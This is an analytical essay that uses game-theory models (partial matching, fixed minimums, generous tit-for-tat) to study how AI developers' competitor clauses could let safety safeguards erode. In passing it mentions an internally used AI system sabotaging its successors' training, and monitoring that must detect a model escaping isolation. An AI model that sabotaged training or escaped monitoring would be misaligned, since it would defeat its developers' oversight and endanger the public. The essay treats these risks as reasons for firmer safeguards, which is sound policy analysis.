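Under a matching rule, each point by which B falls short saves B an amount proportional to c. In the next round A falls short by m points in response, which costs B an amount proportional to b × m, or δbm in today's terms. Cutting therefore doesn't pay if δbm ≥ c, that is, if

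m ≥ c/(δb)

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, m must be at least 1/2.7, or about 0.37. This minimum applies to cuts of any size and duration, because each point cut in each round brings B the same saving and the same later loss. At m = 0.5, for example, a 20-point cut saves B 0.2. A then relaxes by 10 points, so B loses 0.3 in the next round, which is worth 0.27 now, and ends up 0.07 worse off.

The upper limit on m comes from accidents. If both developers use the rule and one slips by d points for one round, the other falls short by md, the first by m²d, and so on. The shortfalls over all rounds add up to

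d + md + m²d + … = d/(1 − m)

This sum is finite only if m is below 1. With d = 20, it is 40 points at m = 0.5, as found earlier, and 200 points at m = 0.9. At m = 1, the 20-point shortfall passes back and forth between the two developers forever.

Partial matching therefore deters cuts and lets accidents die out if m lies between 0.37 and 1. The lower limit rises to 0.69 for a company that thinks each round has an even chance of being the last (δ of about 0.48). At δ = 0.9, it rises to 0.74 if b is 1.5 instead of 3, and at b = 1.1 no matching rate below 1 deters cuts. A rate of 0.5 works only if b is at least 2.2, so the earlier doubts about whether relaxation hurts a rival by as much as 3 matter a good deal.

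### When developers think worse of each other than they should

Under partial matching, the effect of a single mistake fades, but the effect of a steady misjudgement does not. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. If a company judges its rivals by public evidence, it will give them no credit for safeguards they keep private. It also saves money by relaxing its own safeguards, which gives it a motive to believe the worst. Both lead it to underestimate its rivals' safeguards.

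Suppose each developer overestimates the other's shortfall by e points in every round. Each then falls short by m × (the other's shortfall + e). When the two shortfalls have settled at the same level x, x = m(x + e), which gives

x = me/(1 − m)

With e = 10, each developer settles 10 points below full safeguards at m = 0.5 and 90 points below at m = 0.9. At m = 1 they never settle. Both fall another 10 points every round and have no safeguards left after ten rounds, although each meant only to copy the other.

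| Matching rate | B's net result from a 20-point cut (δ = 0.9) | Total shortfall after a 20-point slip | Steady shortfall of each developer when e = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Gains 0.04 | 29 | 4 |
| 0.37 | Breaks even | 32 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Loses 0.07 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.7 | Loses 0.18 | 67 | 23 |
| 0.9 | Loses 0.29 | 200 | 90 |
| 1 | Loses 0.34 | No limit | Grows by 10 a round |

Safeguards can fall even if only one side overestimates the other's shortfall. If A overestimates B's shortfall by 10 points and B reads A correctly, A's shortfall settles at about 7 points and B's at about 3 when m is 0.5. When m is 0.9, they settle at about 47 and 43.

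Halving e through better information halves the steady shortfall, whereas lowering m from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts it to a ninth. On these numbers, a drafter should choose a rate in the lower part of the window, but far enough above 0.37 to allow for having overestimated b. A rate of about 0.5 or 0.6 would do, though the payoffs are too uncertain to justify a more precise figure.

### Staying more protective than the rival

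OpenAI limits how far it may relax by promising to stay more protective than the careless rival, though its condition on overall risk might well stop it sooner. Suppose two developers adopt only the "more protective" condition, and each relaxes as far as it can while staying 5 points above the other. If A falls 20 points below full safeguards, B may then fall 15 below, A 10 and B 5, after which both return to full safeguards. The shortfalls add up to 50 points. With a gap of 1 point instead of 5, they add up to 210. OpenAI doesn't specify a gap, so a company could comply by being barely more protective than its rival, which is practically the same as matching it.

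Still, the condition works between two developers that judge each other's safeguards accurately, since they can't both be more protective than the other. It can fail when they misjudge each other. If each thinks the other's safeguards are 10 points weaker than they are and keeps what it believes is a 5-point lead, both fall by 5 points a round and have no safeguards after 20 rounds. Throughout, each could sincerely claim to be the more careful one. The duty to share information that validates the claim is therefore essential. The decline stops if sharing makes the error smaller than the lead each tries to keep.

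A wider gap would also stop it, but if B knows that A will always stay 5 points above it, B can cut 5 points without any response from A. Under the payoffs used here, that is B's best move, because each of the first 5 points saves it money and each further point costs it 2.7 times what it saves. A 10-point gap would absorb a 10-point misreading but lose 10 points of safeguards.

Suppose a third developer, C, has no such condition and cuts its safeguards by 10 points every round. A and B follow it down, staying 5 points above it. They comply with their clauses in every round, yet when C reaches the bottom they are 95 points short of full safeguards. Under partial matching at m = 0.5 they would be 50 points short, because they would match half of C's fall, which can't exceed 100 points. A fixed minimum would stop them at whatever level the drafter had set. If C would have kept cutting whatever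 A and B did, then A and B gave up those safeguards without deterring anyone.

### Evidence on graded responses

Game theorists and biologists have studied graded responses in the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players choose how much to cooperate. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* describes a version with the same payoffs as the model here. There, a player using partial matching at m = 0.5 cooperates fully if the other player cooperated fully, and half as much if the other player did not cooperate at all.

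When cooperation comes in degrees, a player can cheat subtly by giving slightly less than its partner each time. Biologists have proposed a strategy against this called raise-the-stakes, which opens with a small offer and increases it only if the partner matches it. It suits strangers who have not yet cooperated. Developers that already have safeguards need a rule for reducing them, and the work on errors is more useful for designing one.

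Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that respond in proportion to the partner's last move when players sometimes make mistakes. The cooperative strategies that could resist defectors opened with a high offer, always offered more than the partner had just offered, and cooperated fully only if the partner did. Partial matching from a starting point of full safeguards has all three features, and OpenAI's condition resembles the second feature. Wahl and Nowak also found that cooperation can emerge only if b(1 − p) > c, where p is the error rate. With c = 1, the error rate must be below two-thirds when b = 3, but below about one-sixth when b = 1.2.

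They did not find cooperation to be stable in the long run. More cooperative strategies tended to replace the successful ones, then eventually gave way to defectors. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* likewise finds that a generous strategy does as well as possible against its own kind but can be invaded by uncooperative ones. Something similar could happen as AI developers amend their clauses. If no rival cut its safeguards for several years, a strict response would look needlessly severe, and companies might soften it until m fell below 0.37 and cutting safeguards became advantageous.

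*Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy* (André and Day, 2007) makes the best theoretical argument for exact matching. It models partners who respond to each other for long enough to settle at a stable level of cooperation. An extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by b times the partner's responsiveness, so the level is in balance when responsiveness equals c/b. For very patient players this is the lower end of the window, m = c/b. But André and Day show that when responsiveness is below 1, a few players with a slightly different rule can spread, because they lose almost nothing against the majority and can do much better when they meet each other. Only players who end up matching their partners exactly are safe from this.

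That result concerns populations in which successful strategies spread, and the main analysis leaves out errors. A handful of companies that write their policies deliberately and often misjudge one another are in a different position. When André and Day consider errors, they expect selection to favour players who move only part of the way towards the partner's level each round, because these players don't overreact to a passing mistake. Gradual adjustment doesn't correct bias, however. If A and B both close a fifth of the perceived gap each round, and both overestimate the other's shortfall by 10 points, they still fall by 2 points every round. Even without bias, after a 20-point slip by A they meet halfway and stay 10 points short of full safeguards for good. To recover, the developers need a rule that pulls them back towards full safeguards as well as towards each other.

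Laboratory evidence supports this. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) reports an experiment in which 140 students in Zurich played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project returned 0.4 to every member of the group, so contributing a token cost the giver a net 0.6 and earned the group 1.6 in total. In one part, the students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. In another, they played ten rounds, with new groups each time, and reported what they expected the others to give.

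About 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others did, and 23% gave nothing whatever the others did. On average, a student's stated contribution was 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times the average contribution of the others. In the ten-round part, contributions fell in all six sessions. Free riders sped up the fall but didn't cause it. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, contributions still declined when everyone followed the same average rule, but stayed at the opening level of about 8 tokens when everyone matched the others perfectly. Students also came to expect lower contributions from others, but only because they had watched contributions fall.

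A slope of 0.425 would be inside the window if the students had been copying shortfalls, but the average student would have given only about 9.5 tokens when everyone else gave all 20. A group that followed the average rule exactly would settle at about 1.7. A clause has the same weakness if it sets the developer's response relative to the rival's level ("slightly better than they do") instead of the developer's own full standard ("half as far below it as they are"). Whenever companies skew their readings in their own favour, the first rule drives safeguards down, while the second brings them back up.

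The students met new partners each round, so nobody could punish anyone or build up trust. The experiment therefore shows how contributions fall when people match each other imperfectly, but it is little evidence about deterrence. The students also played for an average of only 35 Swiss francs. Still, the habit of giving a little less than one expects from others is a concern in a company that saves money by relaxing its safeguards.

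### Safeguards of different kinds

The most serious practical objection to matching is that this arithmetic assumes A can express B's safeguards as a number. OpenAI lists quite different protections against malicious users, including models that refuse harmful requests, monitoring of how customers use the model, and limits on who gets access. It also lists protections against a model that itself misbehaves, such as oversight of the model's actions and restricted permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the company relies on different safeguards at different stages, from isolated test environments during research to protections against large-scale misuse after release. If a rival monitors its customers closely but lets almost anyone sign up, nobody can say whether it is 10 points short or 40. A company that combined these safeguards into one score could also choose the weights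 that made its rival look worst, which would make e larger.

One reply is to match within narrower categories. OpenAI already confines an adjustment to one capability area. A clause could also confine it to one type of safeguard, so that a rival's weak misuse filters could justify weaker filters but never weaker monitoring. The clause could build on OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards, in which the company identifies a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a threshold it has to reach. Both sides could then calculate a rival's shortfall from its result on the same test.

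Even then, a clause that lets A move half the distance to a rival's safeguards leaves a good part of the response undecided unless it names the measure. Suppose A's standard requires its filters to stop 95% of test attacks and a rival's stop only 75%. Half of the 20-point gap would let A go down to 85%, but the share of attacks that get through would then triple, from 5% to 15%. If the clause instead compared the shares that get through as a ratio, the rival's share would be five times what A's standard allows. Moving half as far on that scale would multiply A's share by about 2.2, the square root of five, so its filters would have to stop about 89%.

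Matching by type also fails to account for safeguards that substitute for one another. A rival that sells only to vetted customers may have good reason to monitor them less, but a type-by-type comparison would wrongly make it look careless. It would make sense to let A relax a safeguard only if its rival was both weaker on that safeguard and less protective overall. The overall judgement would still be rough, but it would only have to be a yes or no.

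The types of safeguard also differ in how well matching deters. If A relaxes its monitoring, it frees computing power (about 20% of the cost of a training run, a figure Constantin reports), and a competitor would notice the difference. If A relaxes the security of its model weights, it gains less speed, and a theft would harm the public as much as the rival and could never be undone. A clause could allow matching on monitoring but not on weight security.

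Developers could also agree on a scale for comparing safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that standards can create "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes basing shared capability thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first criterion for going beyond those thresholds would be monitorability, or how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity would help establish when two companies' models need the same protections, but not how good those protections are. An agreed test of monitorability would come closer to a safeguard scale, although OpenAI concedes that applying any such standard will take some judgement.

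Without an agreed scale, a clause could rate a rival's safeguards as full, partial or none, but the drafter would have to say which way to round. If a company rates a rival that is 20 points short as "partial" and counts that as 50 points short, it overestimates the shortfall by 30 points, three times the misreading in the examples above. Rounding in the rival's favour avoids that error but leaves the rival free to cut its safeguards by anything up to the next step.

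## Safeguards that no rival's conduct can relax

Under each response rule so far, a sufficiently careless rival can cause a developer to weaken its safeguards a great deal. A fixed minimum prevents this. It is a set of safeguards, defined without mentioning rivals, that the clause never allows the developer to relax. "Our biology filters will stop at least 95% of test attacks" is a fixed minimum. "We will not meaningfully increase overall risk" is a relative test, because whether the developer meets it depends on how much risk other companies have already created. Under that test, the same filters could be compulsory in March and optional in June even if nothing about the developer's own model had changed.

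### The marginal-risk argument, premise by premise

The argument for relative tests is that when a rival's dangerous system is already available, people who want to misuse one can switch to it, so the developer's own safeguards prevent little harm and relaxing them does the public little harm.

The argument is strongest when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone A's filters turn away can download that model and run it without filters. But the conclusion depends on how many people switch and how useful the rival's model is to them. Suppose A's filters turn away 100 would-be attackers and 80 of them move to the rival's model. If that model serves them just as well, A's filters still prevent 20% of the harm. If it is only half as useful to them, A's filters prevent 60%.

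Misuse filters keep most of their value on a model that is more capable than the rival's. Anthropic's thresholds show how large the gap can be. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon. A rival's poorly safeguarded model at the lower threshold is no substitute for a model at the higher one. OpenAI's clause doesn't clearly separate the two cases. A rival's High system can trigger it, and the adjustment then applies to the safeguards OpenAI requires "in that capability area". Only the condition on overall risk would stop OpenAI from citing a rival's High model to justify weaker safeguards on its own Critical model.

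A rival's weak safeguards are an even poorer reason to relax weight security. A rival that offers its model only through its own servers can still add filters, ban users or withdraw the model, but a stolen copy of A's weights is permanent and nobody can correct it. A careless rival can also be a reason for stronger security. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic suggests that developers calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, and that developers inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Under this approach, A would have to count a rival that leaves the regime as a possible thief.

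The argument fails almost completely for harms that need access inside a company. For example, Anthropic's policy covers the danger that an AI system used heavily within a developer could sabotage the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. No outside user is involved, so nobody can switch to a rival, and the risks at different companies add up. If A and B each have a 2% chance of such a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 4%. If A halves its risk, the total falls to about 3%, even if B does nothing to reduce its risk.

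Based on these cases, a drafter could allow a safeguard to be relaxed only if it guards against outside users and the rival's model is at least as capable in the relevant area and can no longer be withdrawn. Few rival releases would meet these conditions.

### How a relative test drifts

Suppose a clause allows any relaxation that raises overall risk by no more than 5% of its current level. Ten relaxations at that limit would raise risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and 15 would more than double it. If two developers take turns, each will have made only five of the first ten relaxations, and each can truthfully claim that none of its own raised risk by much.

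Measuring each relaxation against the risk on a fixed date would stop the drift. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed dates when they judge capabilities. OpenAI uses 2021 for its biology threshold, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither company sets a date for judging whether a relaxation adds risk.

However, if the increase in risk is measured from a fixed date, no relaxation could pass once a rival's release had raised the risk by more than 5%, and the clause would be useless in the situation it was written for. Instead, the clause could limit each developer's own relaxations to adding at most 5% in total since that date, however many steps it took.

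The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also compares models. It reduces some duties for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes. The comparison is with a reference model that has been through the full assessment. This prevents drift as long as a model that used the exception can't become the reference for the next one.

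Anthropic's own partial remedy is a promise to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. This lets readers see drift, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

Drift would happen even if every developer measured its added risk honestly, and GovAI points out that a developer has a reason not to. If Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and then used its old footnote about rivals to get around it, the company would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk was small "even when it wasn't". Estimates of added risk are easy to skew because they depend on how many people would switch, how good the rival's model is and what the rival would have done anyway, all of which are hard for an outsider to check.

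An expensive fixed minimum creates a different temptation, because a developer may insist that its model isn't dangerous enough for the minimum to apply. GovAI also notes that under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The temptation is weaker if the minimum is affordable and takes effect at a low threshold.

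The best argument for the relative test is that it checks what the public cares about, which is whether a safeguard still prevents harm. Keeping one that doesn't wastes money and may block legitimate work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees with Amodei that decisions such as Anthropic's heavy filtering of biology requests came at substantial cost. Spending the same money on defences against pathogens might save more lives. Safeguards also take time. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei called this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. A careful developer that accepts such expense and delay for no benefit may lose its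 place to a careless one.

This is a good argument against a minimum that covers every safeguard, but it is weaker against a small one, because a developer can still apply the relative test to the rest. If a safeguard within the minimum becomes pointless, the developer can remove it by amending its policy in the ordinary way, which at Anthropic needs the board's approval. That is slower than using a competitor clause, but it requires the developer to defend a general judgement about the safeguard rather than point to a rival.

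### Whether a minimum weakens deterrence

A developer that promises never to lower its safeguards below a certain level gives up part of its threat to lower them if a rival does. In the model from the second section (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9), it can give up much of that threat and still deter the rival.

Suppose B drops from 100 points to 0 for one round, which saves it 1. The lowest matching rate that deters this is 0.37, so A would respond by relaxing 37 points and could keep the other 63 fixed whatever B does. If A instead relaxes by a fraction r for two rounds, B loses 3r × (0.9 + 0.81), or 5.13r. Relaxing by about 20 points is then enough to deter B, which seems to allow a fixed minimum of 80.

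With a minimum of 80, A's response deters B only from brief cuts. If B drops its safeguards for two rounds, it saves 1.9 in today's terms. A can relax by only 20 points in each of the next three rounds, so B loses only about 1.46. If B drops its safeguards for good, it saves 1 in every round and loses 0.6 in every round after the first. A longer response doesn't help here, because the minimum caps what B can lose in any round.

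To deter cuts of any length, the response must be at least c/(δb) deep, which is 37 points again. The highest minimum that preserves deterrence is therefore

1 − c/(δb)

or 63 points on these numbers. At exactly 63, a complete cut breaks even for B. There is also a gap if A matches half of B's shortfall. A reaches its minimum once B has cut 74 points, and B can cut the other 26 without any further response. A minimum of 50 avoids this, because it leaves room for A to match half of even a complete cut, and B then ends up 0.35 worse off for each round of it.

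The result depends heavily on how much A's relaxation hurts B and how much B values the future. In the last two rows of the table, cutting first also gives B a lasting lead that A's response can't take away, and A can deter the cut only by staying at its minimum permanently.

| Assumptions | Highest minimum that still deters a complete cut |
|---|---|
| b = 3, δ = 0.9 | 63 |
| b = 2, δ = 0.9 | 44 |
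| b = 1.5, δ = 0.9 | 26 |
| b = 1.1, δ = 0.9 | None; even dropping every safeguard wouldn't deter |
| b = 3, δ = 0.48 | 31 |
| b = 3, δ = 0.9, lasting lead worth 1 | 59 |
| b = 3, δ = 0.9, lasting lead worth 7 | 37 |

The calculation also assumes that every point of A's safeguards matters equally to B. A sensible drafter would put the safeguards that prevent shared disasters into the minimum, and relaxing the rest would hurt B mainly by letting A work faster. If speed accounts for only half of b, the row with b = 1.5 applies, and a minimum above 26 would weaken deterrence.

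If the two aims conflict, the case for the minimum is stronger. It removes the part of A's threat that would most harm the public if carried out, and the evidence that such threats deter AI developers is weak. The minimum also limits the damage from mistakes. With a minimum of 63, the two developers in the previous section that matched each other exactly but kept misjudging each other would stop after four rounds, having lost 37 points instead of all their safeguards. And if the race is a Stag Hunt, in which each developer prefers restraint as long as the others show it, a minimum doesn't weaken deterrence, and it reassures rivals that a misunderstanding can't lower safeguards too far.

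### Which safeguards belong in the minimum

Irreversibility is the most obvious criterion, but it is more useful to ask whether the developer could repair a safeguard before harm followed than whether the harm itself could be reversed. Nearly every safeguard would qualify under the second test. OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks only dangers that are, among other criteria, "instantaneous or irremediable". A company that discovers a gap in its logs can close it, often before anyone has exploited it, but a company whose weights have been copied can do nothing about the copy. Weight security therefore belongs in the minimum, along with a ban on responding to a rival by publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

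A clause should also account for who would be hurt by a lapse. The developer and its rivals can weigh the harm themselves when it falls mainly on them, but outsiders have no say in the contest and receive none of the savings from weaker safeguards. Filters against biological weapons protect mostly outsiders, so a clause should keep them at a set strength unless a rival's published model has made them useless. This is rare, as the first case above showed.

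Safeguards that barely slow a developer down are also good candidates for the minimum, because relaxing them would do a rival little commercial harm and so would deter little. But setting up a protection can take much more time than maintaining it. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Much of that work only has to be done once. After a company has built the clusters, keeping its models in them should slow it far less than the six-week delay suggests. A minimum made up of protections the developer already has is therefore less of a burden than it looks, and harder for the developer to justify abandoning.

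Monitoring during training is the hardest case. Relaxing it frees enough computing power to worry a competitor, but Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring followed the Hugging Face breach, the kind of harm to outsiders that a minimum should prevent. A drafter could divide the safeguard. The minimum would include isolation of models under test and enough monitoring to detect an escape, while broader monitoring, such as review of every ordinary research run, could be relaxed. OpenAI already runs models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The July breach showed that isolation can fail, so the minimum needs some monitoring too.

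### Anthropic's commitment to keep ASL-3

Anthropic's policy contains the clearest example of a fixed minimum. For models that could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, with no exception for rivals' conduct. These protections, which it first applied in May 2025, include classifier guards (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass those guards, continual testing for ways around them, and security measures.

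The promise avoids drift because it sets a fixed minimum, requiring classifier guards at least as robust as Anthropic's first version, called Constitutional Classifiers. The details may change, but Anthropic says the measures will stay at least as robust and that it will publish updates in its Risk Reports. GovAI describes this as one of several explicitly unilateral commitments in the 2026 policy, "albeit relatively modest ones". The old footnote about rivals had applied to these protections too, so the new policy made the commitment to them firmer, but it weakened the promise of stronger ones. Security able to withstand theft by states (RAND Security Level 4) now appears only among the recommendations for the industry.

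Anthropic seems to be building on the minimum. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed a goal in October 2026 to find weaknesses in its own classifiers at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find ways around the safeguards. It compared an automated testing system with bounties run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic set this goal and reported the result itself, and finding more weaknesses doesn't by itself make the classifiers stronger.

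The commitment has some limits that another drafter might want to avoid:

- It fixes the measures and not the result. A filter as robust as the first version will protect less if attackers improve or if the model behind it becomes more dangerous.
- Anthropic can amend it. In May 2025, shortly before first applying ASL-3, the company changed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't warrant the protection, which may well be right, but the change shows that a fixed minimum is only as firm as the amendment procedure.
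- It is weakest where mistakes would be hardest to reverse. At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of activities, such as logging all critical AI development, assessing its models' behaviour, pursuing ambitious security research and publishing the findings. It leaves the demand for a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely to the industry-wide recommendations.

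The last limit has become more pressing since Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### What the law already fixes

A law can set a minimum level of protection that no competitor clause can override and no company can amend. At the end of 2026, the main AI laws do this only in part, because they mostly let developers choose the level themselves.

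The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a safeguard that no rival's conduct can relax. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep those models adequately secure, with no exception for when a rival is careless. The research centre CSET describes the code of practice as a voluntary aid to complying with the Act, and the European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of providers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that under the code a developer weighs its model's risks against criteria for acceptable risk that it has set in advance. If a rival later cuts its safeguards, the developer's criteria therefore stay the same unless the developer rewrites them.

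The code also tells developers to consider the wider context of AI development, but the developments that Gilbert + Tobin lists don't include other companies' weak safeguards. Those it does list, including scaling laws, new model designs and forecasts of computing power, are mostly reasons to expect more risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't set the strength of the safeguards. A developer could presumably include a competitor clause in its framework and use it without breaking the law. OpenAI filed its Frontier Governance Framework, which has no such clause, instead of its Preparedness Framework, which has one. The promise in the filed framework not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk therefore has some legal force, although OpenAI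 decides what is acceptable.

Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the ASL-3 commitment in its main policy doesn't automatically become enforceable. According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, it omits the kind of harm for which the marginal-risk argument is weakest. A drafter who wants a minimum to have legal force in California should put it in the framework the law requires and make it cover models used inside the company.

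New York nearly adopted a firmer rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal law could replace these state rules. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would override much state law, though thezvi doubts that it is clearly better than no bill. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. A separate bill, still in preparation, would let the commerce secretary order safety tests before release. Amodei's own outline, as Mathur describes it, goes further and would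 let regulators block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. A regulator with that power could enforce minimum safeguards whatever a company's clause allowed.

Until then, developers could agree on a common minimum among themselves, but InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that coordination among the large AI companies could count as restricting output under American competition law. Amodei has suggested an exemption for cooperation on safety, while OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thinks none is needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them preserve their lead by letting them set everyone else's standards. A company that adopts a minimum alone avoids the legal problem and is less open to Gomez's objection, because its minimum binds nobody else.

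## Forgiving lapses when information is unreliable

A fixed minimum limits how far a mistake can lower safeguards, but it doesn't stop a developer from responding to one. The mistake can be a slip, in which a rival's safeguards fail unintentionally, or a misreading, in which a developer wrongly believes that a rival has cut its safeguards. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a slip, and a rival with a strict clause could have cited it as proof of weak safeguards and relaxed its own just as OpenAI was increasing its monitoring.

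### How one error becomes a feud

Tit-for-tat starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. When each developer can choose only full safeguards or none, this amounts to exact matching. Suppose both developers use it and A misreads B once.

| Round | What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both keep full safeguards, but A believes B has dropped them | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | A copies the cut it thinks it saw; B copies A's full safeguards | 3 | −1 |
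| 3 | A copies B's full safeguards; B copies A's cut | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | The same as round 2, and so on | 3 | −1 |

Each developer now averages 1 a round instead of 2, and each can point to a real cut by the other as its reason. Only another error can end the pattern. If A fails to notice one of B's cuts, both return to full safeguards. If A wrongly sees a cut in a round when B kept its safeguards, both end up with none. These two errors are equally likely, so in the long run the developers spend a quarter of the time with full safeguards, half alternating and a quarter with no safeguards.

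The average payoff is 1 no matter how rare errors are, as long as they sometimes occur. Let p be the long-run share of rounds in which a developer keeps its safeguards, and let ε be the chance of misreading a move. A developer keeps its safeguards if its rival kept them in the previous round and the developer read this correctly, or if the rival cut them and the developer misread the cut. So p = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which gives p = 1/2 for any ε above zero. The average payoff is 3 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 1. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

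Rare errors take longer to cause the damage, which matters to a developer that discounts the future. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, derives the payoff for this case. With the numbers used here, the average discounted payoff is 1 + (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − 2ε)). At δ = 0.9, it is 1.85 if developers misread 1% of moves and 1.53 if they misread 5%. But the public doesn't discount in this way, and it bears the risk in every round when a developer has dropped its safeguards.

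### Ignoring a share of lapses

Generous tit-for-tat copies the rival's full safeguards but ignores a randomly chosen share g of its lapses. A clause using it might read, "If we confirm a lapse by a rival, a random draw will decide whether we respond."

Too much generosity removes the deterrent. B saves c by cutting its safeguards for one round. A responds with probability 1 − g, which costs B an average of b(1 − g) a round later. Cutting therefore doesn't pay if δb(1 − g) ≥ c, or

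g ≤ 1 − c/(δb)

This limit is 2/3 for very patient developers and 0.63 at δ = 0.9. At g = 2/3, a lapse brings retaliation one time in three, and each retaliation brings another one time in three. The average number of retaliations per lapse is therefore 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, compared with an endless series under strict tit-for-tat.

Misreadings lower the limit on generosity, because a developer that sometimes punishes good conduct and sometimes misses bad conduct gives its rival less reason to behave well. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* considers a player who copies the other's last move with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. A rational opponent will always cooperate if p is above a threshold and always defect if it is below. With the payoffs used here the threshold is 2/3, so a developer that misread its rival more than a third of the time would fail to deter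 defection even if it never forgave a lapse. With a misreading rate of ε, the limit on generosity becomes 1 − c/(δb(1 − 2ε)). At δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.59 if developers misread 5% of moves and 0.54 if they misread 10%.

| Share of lapses ignored (g) | Average retaliations after one slip | Long-run payoff per round, 5% misread | B's result from one deliberate cut, δ = 0.9, 5% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
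| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | Loses 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.53 | Loses 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.77 | Loses 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.91 | Loses 0.22 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.95 | Gains 0.19 |

Ignoring a quarter of lapses recovers about three-quarters of the loss and keeps more than half of the deterrent. Raising the share from one half to two-thirds recovers almost nothing more and makes cutting safeguards profitable. A drafter who is unsure of b should therefore set the share well below the limit.

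The limit of 0.63 equals the highest fixed minimum in the previous section because generosity, partial matching and a fixed minimum all weaken the same threat. Their effects multiply, so if A matches half of a rival's shortfall and ignores half of all lapses, its average response is a quarter of the shortfall, well below the 0.37 needed. A developer that matches half of the shortfall can ignore at most 26% of lapses, or about 18% if it misreads 5% of moves. It also needs forgiveness less, because the effect of a single error fades on its own at that matching rate.

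### Waiting for a second lapse

Under tit-for-two-tats, a developer responds only if its rival has fallen short in two consecutive rounds. A clause based on this rule could read, "We will relax a safeguard only if we have confirmed a lapse by the same rival in each of the last two release cycles." A single slip or misreading then triggers no response. If developers misread 5% of moves, false alarms trigger a response about once in 400 rounds, compared with once in 20 under tit-for-tat.

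But a rival that cuts its safeguards every other round never triggers a response. It alternates between earning 3 and 2, for an average of 2.5, while the developer that tolerates this averages 0.5. The rule also responds one round late to a permanent cut. B earns 3 in each of two rounds and nothing afterward, so the threat deters B only if 3 + 3δ ≤ 2/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least 0.58 instead of 1/3.

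A drafter can close the most obvious loophole by counting lapses over a longer period. If two lapses within any four rounds trigger a response, a rival can cut safeguards without penalty only every fourth round, which gains it an average of 0.25 per round instead of 0.5. Misreadings would then cause a false response about once in 140 rounds. Lengthening the period further makes the rule harder to exploit but less tolerant of error. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* shows more generally that imperfect monitoring forces a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

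### Accepting a response to one's own error

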